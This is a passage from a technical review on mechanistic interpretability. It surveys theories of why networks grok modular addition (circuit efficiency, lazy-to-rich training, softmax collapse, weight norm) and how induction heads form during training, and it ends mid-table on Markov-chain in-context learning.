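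*Clustering Head* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2024) introduced sparse modular addition, in which only some of the tokens in a sequence count towards the sum, so the network has to select the right tokens as well as add them. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, an ICML 2026 paper on the same task, describes attention circuits called clustering heads that emerge during training and can solve the task. Learning had two stages, and the loss sometimes spiked.

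The ICML study attributes the spikes to high curvature in the normalisation layers. When curvature is high, a small change to the weights can sharply alter the slope of the loss, so an ordinary update can overshoot. This explanation can't account for the slingshots that Nanda and colleagues saw, because their transformer had no normalisation layers. The two learning stages also don't confirm the frequency race, because selecting tokens is an additional problem that the race doesn't cover.

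Attention heads can also compete and cooperate. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a task in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions. All heads first focused on the most important group and later specialised in different ones. This resembles Tian's change from independent to interactive learning, although the heads learned positions rather than frequencies.

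The parts of a larger circuit can also form at different times. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a transformer that does modular arithmetic with both numbers and variables. The model learned the addition circuit in the first 5,000 steps, when it was only beginning to look up the values of variables. Accuracy on problems with variables then rose rapidly between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the equals sign began to attend cleanly to the two operands.

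### Which predictions have support in transformers

The accounts agree that individual neurons tend towards single frequencies, that the initial weights influence which ones, and that interactions between neurons or frequencies shape the final set. The evidence in transformers with learned attention is much stronger for the finished structure than for the process that produces it:

| Prediction | Networks without attention | Transformers with learned attention |
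|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses mainly one frequency | observed by He and colleagues | observed in 433 of 512 neurons by Nanda and colleagues |
| A neuron's output weights have the same frequency | observed by He and colleagues | observed at k = 14 by Nanda and colleagues |
| The output phase is twice the input phase | observed by He and colleagues | not tested in these studies |
| Frequencies that start strong tend to survive | tested by intervention by Ding and colleagues | not tested in these studies |
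| Weight decay helps the general solution to emerge | observed by Wang and colleagues and Tian | observed by Nanda and colleagues |
| The data needed grows as M log M | observed by Tian | barely compatible with existing runs |

The public archive of Nanda and colleagues' main run includes the weights at epoch 0, which allows a first test of the race. A researcher could rank the 56 frequencies by their strength in the initial embedding and see where the five key frequencies fall. If initial strength had no influence, all five would land in the top half about 2.6 per cent of the time. A stronger test would repeat Ding and colleagues' intervention in the transformer by boosting a frequency that normally disappears and retraining with the same seed and data.

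## Why the generalising circuit overtakes memorisation

Competition between frequencies explains how a general rule can form, but not why a network that already answers every training example correctly comes to rely on that rule. Researchers have proposed that the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does, that the network learns new features late, that rounding errors and excessive growth in the logits delay learning, and that the total size of the weights controls the speed of learning. A 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, as summarised in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), found that support for these explanations varies with the task, architecture and training settings.

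### Circuit efficiency

Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights back down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the outcome depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning the size of the logits it produces per unit of parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can keep its logits the same with smaller weights by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

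Varma and colleagues used a simulation to show that a more efficient generalising circuit produces grokking if memorisation is faster to learn. The simulated network contains two fixed lookup tables, and gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each. The generalising table is right on every input, while the memorising table is right on the training data and confidently wrong elsewhere. The memorising table needed twice the norm to produce the same logits but started with a much larger gradient, so it dominated at first. The generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and test loss then fell. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, test loss stayed high. When both tables learned equally fast, the network generalised without a delay.

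The settings of the simulation also determine how much memorisation remains. A table of strength w adds a penalty proportional to P²w^(5/3), where P is its norm at strength 1. Only the sum of the two strengths affects the training logits, so for a given sum, the penalty is lowest when a slight increase in either strength would add the same amount to it. With norms of 1 for the rule (G) and 2 for memorisation (M), this gives w_G^(2/3) = 4w_M^(2/3), or w_G = 8w_M. Memorisation therefore shrinks to an eighth of the rule's strength.

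The cost of the rule shouldn't depend on the size of the training set, because the rule already gives the right answer for any example a researcher adds. Memorisation has to store each new example, which takes extra weight. As an invented illustration, suppose that a logit of 10 on every right answer costs the rule 1,200 units of squared norm, and costs memorisation 1 unit per training example:

| Training examples | Cost of memorisation | Cost of the rule | Cheaper |
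|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1,200 | memorisation |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | equal |
| 3,800 | 3,800 | 1,200 | the rule |

Varma and colleagues call the crossing point, here 1,200 examples, the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it shouldn't move the crossing point.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measures separately the parameter norm that memorising and generalising networks need to produce the same logits. The memorising networks were one-layer transformers trained on randomly labelled sums, which a network can only memorise. The generalising ones were trained on enough data that the cosines of Fourier multiplication made up over 95 per cent of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the norm needed rose for the memorising networks but not for the generalising ones. It also varied widely between seeds,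 and the most efficient memorising networks could need a smaller norm than generalising ones.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides the outcome, a network that has learned a general rule should lose it when trained further on a small enough subset of the data. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continuing on a small subset. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but on the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. This happened at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The second stage added no new examples, so the networks didn't lose the rule by learning new data.

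Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. In at least six, test accuracy rose late and ended at a partial level, a result they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for a long time, some for millions of epochs, before generalising fully. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, because training could also settle on one circuit.

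Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation in 40,000 epochs when they trained on 10 to 20 per cent of the sums. The long runs in the semi-grokking experiment used 12 to 16 per cent, so some of their networks that appeared only to memorise might have generalised with much longer training.

The two experiments gave different critical sizes. Ungrokking networks ended with a test accuracy of about 0.7 when trained on roughly 800 to 1,000 sums, whereas a semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. If the critical size depended only on the task, the starting point shouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They also found that networks that started from the rule always reached a lower training loss than those that started from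 random weights. Comparing efficiency can therefore identify which solution is better under weight decay, but not whether the optimiser will reach it.

If efficiency drives the takeover, the total norm should fall across checkpoints while the rule's share of the logits rises. Varma and colleagues saw this in a run they picked at random. The norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. By step 1,500 the rule contributed more to the correct logits than memorisation did, and test loss began to fall around step 3,500. The researchers measured memorisation as whatever remained of the logits after removing the cosines. This tends to overestimate the rule's contribution because memorised answers also contain some of every frequency. The rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues measured during circuit formation also fits this account.

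Some networks grok without weight decay, which is the main evidence that efficiency is not a complete explanation. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits. They also do not explain why the rule is slower to learn.

### From lazy to rich learning

A network can fit its training data while barely changing its internal features. In this lazy regime, its output is approximately

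f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is the list of initial weights and ∇f(w₀, x) describes how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only finds a way to combine them. In the rich regime, the sensitivities themselves change, so the network can develop features that suit the task.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking is a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one. They expect it when the network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and there is enough data to learn the rule but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

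In a simple example, a network had to learn the square of a weighted sum of its inputs, although its initial features were mostly linear. It first fitted the training data partly with linear functions, which made test loss rise. Its weights began to line up with the true rule only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and test loss then fell.

They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90 per cent of the sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared error. It grokked without weight decay, and its weight norm rose throughout, so the pressure towards smaller weights in Varma and colleagues' theory can't explain this run.

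Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy a network is by multiplying its output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly move. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it made the delay disappear. The constant had the same effect on images of handwritten digits and on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where a constant of 0.15 removed the delay. The transformer experiment still used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an adaptive optimiser. Kumar and colleagues say that the effect of such optimisers on grokking remains poorly understood.

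Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that such a transition can be sharp. Their proof covers smooth networks that have no bias terms, a small weight decay λ, and initial weights multiplied by a large factor s. The initial weights shrink roughly as s·e^(−λt), and the network stays lazy as long as this product is large. The transition comes at about t = (log s)/λ, so raising s from 10 to 100 doubles the wait, as does halving the weight decay. In experiments on addition modulo 97, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay delayed generalisation. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but gradually.

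In Lyu and colleagues' proof, the network moves after the transition towards the smallest weights that still separate the right answers from the wrong ones by a fixed margin. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by the most efficient solution, so with weight decay the two theories largely agree about where training ends. Varma and colleagues don't explain the delay, which Lyu and colleagues derive from fixed features.

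The preference for small weights doesn't always help generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the lazy solution generalises but the small-norm solution doesn't. The network reached perfect test accuracy early, then lost much of it, an effect they call misgrokking. Like ungrokking, it shows that long training can favour a solution that generalises worse.

If lazy training causes the delay, the sensitivities should stay close to their initial values while training loss falls, and then change before test loss does. Computing ∇f at each checkpoint tests this. The results of He and colleagues count against a strict version of this explanation, because many neurons in their networks had already developed a dominant frequency during memorisation.

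Linear models provide a clearer counterexample, since their features never change. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. When there are fewer training examples than weights, the examples don't determine some combinations of weights. The initial values of those combinations don't affect the training loss, but they cause errors on unseen inputs until weight decay removes them. A late rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't always require a move to rich learning, although a network can't acquire the Fourier circuit without learning features.

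### Rounding errors and runaway logits

Neither theory explains why cross-entropy networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many of these failures to rounding in the softmax sum, which drops any exponential too small to change the total. This happens when the right answer's logit is about 16 above the others in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 36 above in 64-bit. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. The paper calls this softmax collapse.

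The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. With more data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened earlier at 32-bit precision than at 64-bit. To test whether the missing gradient was responsible, they set the right answer's gradient to zero in another network, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

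They then replaced the softmax with StableMax, which swaps the exponential for a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With logits of 10 and −10, the ordinary softmax makes the first answer about 485 million times as likely as the second, whereas StableMax makes it 121 times as likely. With StableMax, networks that had only memorised grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

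The logits grow so large because scaling them up is an easy way to lower the loss. In a network of L layers without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2^L. Once every training answer is right, this lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, updates pointed increasingly along the current weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

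Their second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient g before each update:

g − ((w · g)/(w · w))w.

If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the weights leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to them. An update in that direction can change how the network solves the task but can't simply scale up the weights. A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with this method reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 updates, with no initial period of overfitting. Updates at right angles to the weights can never reduce their norm, so the network didn't generalise by shrinking its weights.

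On this view, weight decay works by counteracting the growth in scale, and the network generalises late because it keeps scaling up its logits until the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss. Anyone with saved checkpoints can test this by plotting the share of training examples whose loss is exactly zero and the angle between the updates and the weights. Both are worth checking in any run without weight decay before concluding that a network can't learn the rule.

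Rounding explains why learning stops, but not why continued learning leads to the rule. Squared error has no softmax, and the loss increases when logits grow beyond their targets. This is consistent with shallow networks generalising when trained with squared error and no weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer fail to generalise in the same settings.

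### The size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explained grokking by the weight norm. They proposed that networks generalise best within a narrow range of norms, the Goldilocks zone, and that large initial weights take a long time to shrink into it. Lyu and colleagues objected that for many networks, scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the predictions. Such a network can represent the same solutions at any norm, so the range can't explain generalisation unless the norm affects how the network learns.

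Several experiments show that grokking does not generally require a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while the norm rose continuously. The norm also rose in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues and with StableMax. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. The norm could still affect how long grokking takes, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear.

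Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed. They first let networks train freely on addition modulo 59. At a weight decay of 1, these networks grokked at a norm of about 55, whether they trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the pairs. In new runs with the same seeds, Truong and colleagues waited until after memorisation and then rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation. The table gives the median number of steps to 90 per cent test accuracy:

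| Norm relative to the free run | Network without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so they did not have to reach a threshold norm first. Each 15 per cent increase in the norm, up to 1.15, roughly tripled the time to grok in the network without attention and multiplied it by about ten in the transformer. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, none of the networks held at 1.30 would have generalised, and a researcher might have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

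A larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, which could be the real cause of the delay. If so, raising the learning rate should compensate, but an eightfold increase at a fixed norm shortened the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Raising the relative norm from 0.85 to 1.30 lengthened it by a factor of 19. The effect also depended on holding the norm fixed. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue, the time stayed within about 15 per cent of the free run.

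Layer normalisation largely removed the effect, because it makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output. Nanda and colleagues' network doesn't use layer normalisation, so the result could apply to it. Truong and colleagues didn't manipulate the Fourier circuit itself. Measuring restricted loss at checkpoints from the clamped runs would show whether a high norm slows the circuit's growth or only delays when it overtakes memorisation.

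These findings are also compatible with the success of ⊥Grad. Under ordinary training, the weight norm rises sharply during memorisation and then has to fall. ⊥Grad blocks growth along the current weights and so prevents much of that rise, which may be one reason the delay disappears.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Opposite changes in different neurons can offset each other in the total norm. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the parity of three relevant bits out of 40, using 1,000 examples. At each checkpoint, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing a prediction, starting with those with the smallest input weights. The number of neurons left measures how many control the output.

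This number fell by orders of magnitude as the networks generalised. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three bits its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues found a more compact construction with six. The neurons in the final subnetwork grew rapidly just before the transition, while most of the others shrank towards zero. After the transition, the small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions.

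These results fit the efficiency account, because weight decay can favour a few large neurons rather than a thousand smaller ones. They also show why a falling total norm doesn't mean the generalising circuit is shrinking. However, Merrill and colleagues observed the neurons grow without intervening on them, so the evidence that this growth causes the transition is indirect.

Counting neurons would be a poor way to find the circuit for modular addition, because the trained transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses few frequencies but most of its neurons. The competition may be similar in both networks, but a researcher has to look for sparsity in the units the circuit uses, which here are frequencies.

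### What speeds up grokking

Some methods for removing the delay follow from the theories. *Position* (2025) recommends starting the network in the rich regime, which a researcher can do by shrinking the initial weights, the inputs or the output, or by enlarging the targets. ⊥Grad, Grokfast and *NeuralGrok* (2025) modify the gradient instead. Grokfast amplifies the components that change slowly during training, and *NeuralGrok* transforms the gradient with a neural network.

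Stronger weight decay is the simplest option, but it can prevent learning. *NeuralGrok* reports that raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 made Grokfast quicker on a + b modulo 97, but prevented the model from learning ac + bd − e modulo 7 in the same number of steps. With ordinary training, the higher value prevented even memorisation in all four experiments.

Shortening the delay rarely reveals its cause, because most of these methods change several things at once. Smaller initial weights, for example, reduce the norm and also make the network less lazy. The clamp of Truong and colleagues is more informative because it holds one quantity constant and keeps the seed, data and earlier training the same.

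### Where the accounts conflict

Many of the apparent contradictions come from different training conditions. Varma and colleagues studied cross-entropy with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Kumar and colleagues' example without weight decay uses squared error, which doesn't favour ever-larger logits. Prieto and colleagues mostly studied cross-entropy without weight decay, where the logits can grow until they cause rounding errors. All three mechanisms could operate in one network. Slow feature learning could delay the general rule, and weight decay could later favour it while keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue.

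Weight decay may not be necessary for grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with about 12,000 parameters on 80 per cent of the sums modulo 10, using ten seeds per setting. Two seeds grokked without weight decay. A weight decay of 0.1 made grokking much more likely, with nine seeds grokking, but none did when it was raised to 1.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with other kinds of regularisation, including a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and one that favours simpler weight matrices. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with the first penalty, so its effect must depend on the network or how researchers apply it. Since these penalties favour different solutions from ordinary weight decay, efficiency may need a broader definition than logits per unit of norm.

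The theories also predict how the weight decay, λ, affects the timing of the transition. In Lyu and colleagues' formula, the time to the transition is proportional to 1/λ, and the *Omnigrok* account implies the same relationship. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs that grokked and found that the time varied with λ^(−0.64). Halving the weight decay would therefore lengthen the wait by a factor of about 1.6, not 2. The formula is right that the wait grows as weight decay falls, but it misses part of what happens in ordinary training, where the initial weights aren't especially large.

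The speed of memorisation also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and to generalise. It found that memorisation takes roughly 12e^(11.1f) epochs, depending mainly on f, the share of the model's storage capacity that the dataset fills. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity would take about 37 epochs to memorise, and one that fills half would take about 3,100. This could explain why the delay before generalisation disappears with large training sets, since the network may learn the rule before it has finished memorising. Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code as input, which made the sums harder to memorise even though the rule was still addition modulo 113.

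## Following induction heads as they form

An induction head is a circuit that small language models use on ordinary text. It continues a pattern that has already occurred, so after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" it promotes "sat". Researchers understand it in similar detail to the modular addition circuit, even though ordinary text has no single rule and no table of answers small enough to check in full. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that an induction head applies the same rule whatever the tokens are and doesn't store which ones tend to follow each other. This makes it a generalising circuit, and it tends to form within a short stretch of training.

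### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose the text so far is "A B … A", where each letter stands for a token. The circuit predicts B in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the A just before it and adds a copy of A to the residual stream at B. The stream there now contains B itself and, in other directions, a mark that means "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the last A forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys depend on the marks that the previous-token head left, so B gets the highest score.
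3. The head copies B from that position and raises B's logit.

The induction head attends to B because B's vector contains a mark identifying the token before it, and the head then copies B itself. A single ordinary layer can't do this, because a head scores a position using only the vector already there, and before the first layer runs, B's vector contains nothing about the previous token.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism in two-layer attention-only transformers and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's performance this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches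 and to the first token of the text recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, recovered another 10 per cent. The three steps therefore describe the previous-token head almost completely, but leave out part of what the induction head does.

Some models use another mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of an earlier head that attends from the last A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. A researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss this mechanism.

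### Measuring the heads and the behaviour

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. To calculate it at one checkpoint:

1. Draw a block of random tokens, say 50, repeat it once, and put a start-of-sequence token in front.
2. Run the model and record the head's attention weights.
3. For each token in the second copy, take the weight on the token that followed its first occurrence, which is 49 positions back.
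4. Average these weights over all positions in the second copy and over several random sequences.

A head that attended equally to its own position and every earlier one would score about 0.014 in this example, and a perfect induction head would score 1. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could find a plausible next word without matching anything. The start token gives a head somewhere to attend when there is no match. Olsson and colleagues left the start token out of their copying test by mistake, and some heads that matched prefixes on real text got unusually low scores.

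The copying score measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. The researcher multiplies the head's output by the unembedding to get its contribution to every logit, subtracts the average contribution, and checks how much the attended token gains. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. The two scores can differ widely. One head in their largest model, which attended to the matching words in translated sentences, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further.

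The in-context learning score measures the whole model's behaviour. It is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. If the losses are 2.8 and 3.2, the score is −0.4, and the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

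This score can mislead when researchers use it to judge an ablation. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads improved the score. Some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from repetition in the text. When an ablation damages the model's ability to predict them from general knowledge, repetition accounts for more of its remaining ability to predict them.

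Olsson and colleagues also measure prefix matching from the weights. They multiply the matrices along the path from a token, through an earlier head, to the keys of a later head. This gives a table of how strongly the later head attends for each combination of current token and preceding token. They add up the tables for all earlier heads, weighting each by how much that head attends to the previous token on a sample text, and then sum the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. A large positive sum means that the later head tends to attend to tokens that follow earlier copies of the current token. In small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with the prefix-matching score. It would miss the GPT-2 version, which works through the query rather than the keys.

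### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues applied these measures to 34 models, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and each was saved at 200 checkpoints over about 10 billion tokens. Six full-scale models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time.

In models with more than one layer, several measurements changed together at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. The gap between the losses at tokens 50 and 500 widened from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The training loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

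Losses on individual tokens changed in the way an induction head would change them. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it follows "Mrs", because the earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The models might have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as one result. The evidence is also coarser for the large models. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains about 50 checkpoints of a small model, but at most one of a full-scale model, whose checkpoints follow a doubling schedule. All the models in a series saw the same text in the same order, except for a set trained only on books. Those models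 went through the same change, so it doesn't depend on one dataset.

To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. They replaced each key with a mixture of the key at that position and the one before it:

k′[j] = s·k[j] + (1 − s)·k[j − 1],

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If s is 0, the position of B has A's key, so a single head can find B when the current token is A. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the phase change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. If in-context learning had depended mainly on some other ability that develops at the same time, making induction easier should not have moved it.

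Ablation gave the strongest evidence. At each checkpoint of the small models, Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easy to interpret because the logits of such a model are close to the sum of a separate contribution from each head and a term that depends only on the current token.

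With MLPs, the contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head can disrupt neurons that only needed its usual output as a background level, or have little effect because another head does the same job. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the full-scale models. The cost of testing every head grows faster than the model, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times the computation. They rate their own evidence as follows:

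| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads provide some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads provide most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Even where the evidence is strong, it applies best to the time of the phase change. The in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 in size for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. But the loss on token 50 kept falling, and lowering the loss by 0.4 is probably harder from a better starting point. Other mechanisms could have taken over part of in-context learning without changing the score.

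### Three numbers that describe the formation

Observing the phase change doesn't explain its timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive the order in which the parts of the circuit form. In their task, the network receives N pairs, each an item followed by a label, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The pairs are new every time, so memorising them doesn't help.

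The network has two attention layers with one head each and an output layer. To simplify the analysis, each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. If each item is a list of 64 numbers, the network has about 115,000 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that if all weights start at zero and each update uses the whole data distribution, training can only move the weights along 19 directions. In their experiments, three of these grew large, and together they form an induction head:

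| Parameter | What it controls | Time until it emerges |
|---|---|---|
| γ | the output layer uses what the second layer retrieves | proportional to N |
| β | the second layer matches the repeated item with the item copied to each label | proportional to N² |
| α | the first layer attends from each label to its item | proportional to N² |

They always emerge in this order, so the previous-token head, which comes first when the circuit runs, is the last part to form.

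Untrained attention averages everything in the context. The average contains a little of the right label, about one part in N, so passing it to the output lowers the loss slightly, and γ begins to grow. Once the output layer is in place, attending to the right label in the second layer also lowers the loss. The labels are already slightly distinguishable there, because the untrained first layer has mixed some of each item into the positions after it, most strongly into its own label. This signal is weaker by another factor of about N, so β takes time proportional to N² to grow. When β and γ are large, precise attention to the previous token lowers the loss a lot, and α rises quickly.

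Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simulations. They also trained a network in which only the three parameters could change and the other 16 directions were held fixed. The head formed in much the same way, and slightly faster.

The proof of the timing assumes that the vectors for all items and labels are at right angles to each other and that the question is always about the last pair. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task developed the same three-part structure, which supports the description of the finished circuit. This result doesn't confirm that the parts form in the same order in a model trained on text, where the weights start from random values and other circuits form at the same time.

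### How data and starting weights affect the outcome

Text contains many pairs of words that a model can memorise. "Alan" often precedes "Turing" in books on computer science, so a model can predict "Turing" without having seen the name earlier in the text. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) add such associations to the analysis in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Their two-layer model has a fourth important parameter, δ, which maps a token directly to its usual partner. This mapping needs one change to the weights, whereas the induction head needs three, and δ grew first in their experiments.

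After that, the memorised answers are already right on much of the data, which no longer contributes to the gradient for the induction head. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens with no fixed partner, and v the share of questions about common tokens where the answer differs from the usual one. The induction head's gradient shrinks to about

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, this is 0.28, so the induction head gets just over a quarter of the signal it would have without memorisation. If both are zero, almost nothing remains.

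Repetition has the opposite effect. Words in real documents are bursty, meaning a word that appears once is likely to appear again. Musat and colleagues prove that if the relevant pair occurs b times in the context, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large, as long as the context contains many more irrelevant pairs. These formulas predict which of two datasets should produce an induction head sooner, but not when one will form in a particular language model, because they describe the gradient in an attention-only network with a simple vocabulary.

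The starting weights can also determine which heads form the circuit. A model with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial weights and recorded which circuit formed. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its own matching weight started large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 was more likely to form when a weight from the circuit in layers 1 and 2 started large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a large initial weight of its own and another from the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

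Musat and colleagues explain this by which parts the circuits share. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so each helps the other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs its previous-token head in layer 2, which conflicts with using that layer for matching. It also competes with the circuit in layers 1 and 3 for layer 3, so a strong start for it can hold that circuit back and let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. They report that the training curves of 12 seeds appear to support this account.

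Ding and colleagues found that a frequency's initial strength predicted its survival well in modular addition. For induction heads, a circuit's initial strength is not enough to predict its survival without knowing how competing circuits develop. Tracking only the head with the highest final score would miss this competition, so it makes sense to plot the scores of all heads from the first checkpoint.

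### Memorising and generalising on Markov chains

When a model is trained on text, it is hard to tell how much it has memorised. Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it, allow an exact comparison between a model's predictions and those of known methods. After "A B A C A B A", a model can estimate the next state in at least two ways. It can count how often each state has occurred, which gives A a probability of 4/7, or count what followed each earlier A, which gives B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) studies networks that learn the second method. A statistical induction head attends to all earlier successors of the current state and averages them, whereas an ordinary induction head would copy one.

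Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of K chains, each with ten states. The network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone, which also works on new chains. Or it can memorise the K chains, work out which of them produced the sequence, and use the stored probabilities. Each approach can use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four strategies. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the ideal predictions of each strategy and traced the circuits by replacing one connection at a time with its average value:

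| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | layer 1 averages over the sequence, and its MLP converts the average into a prediction |
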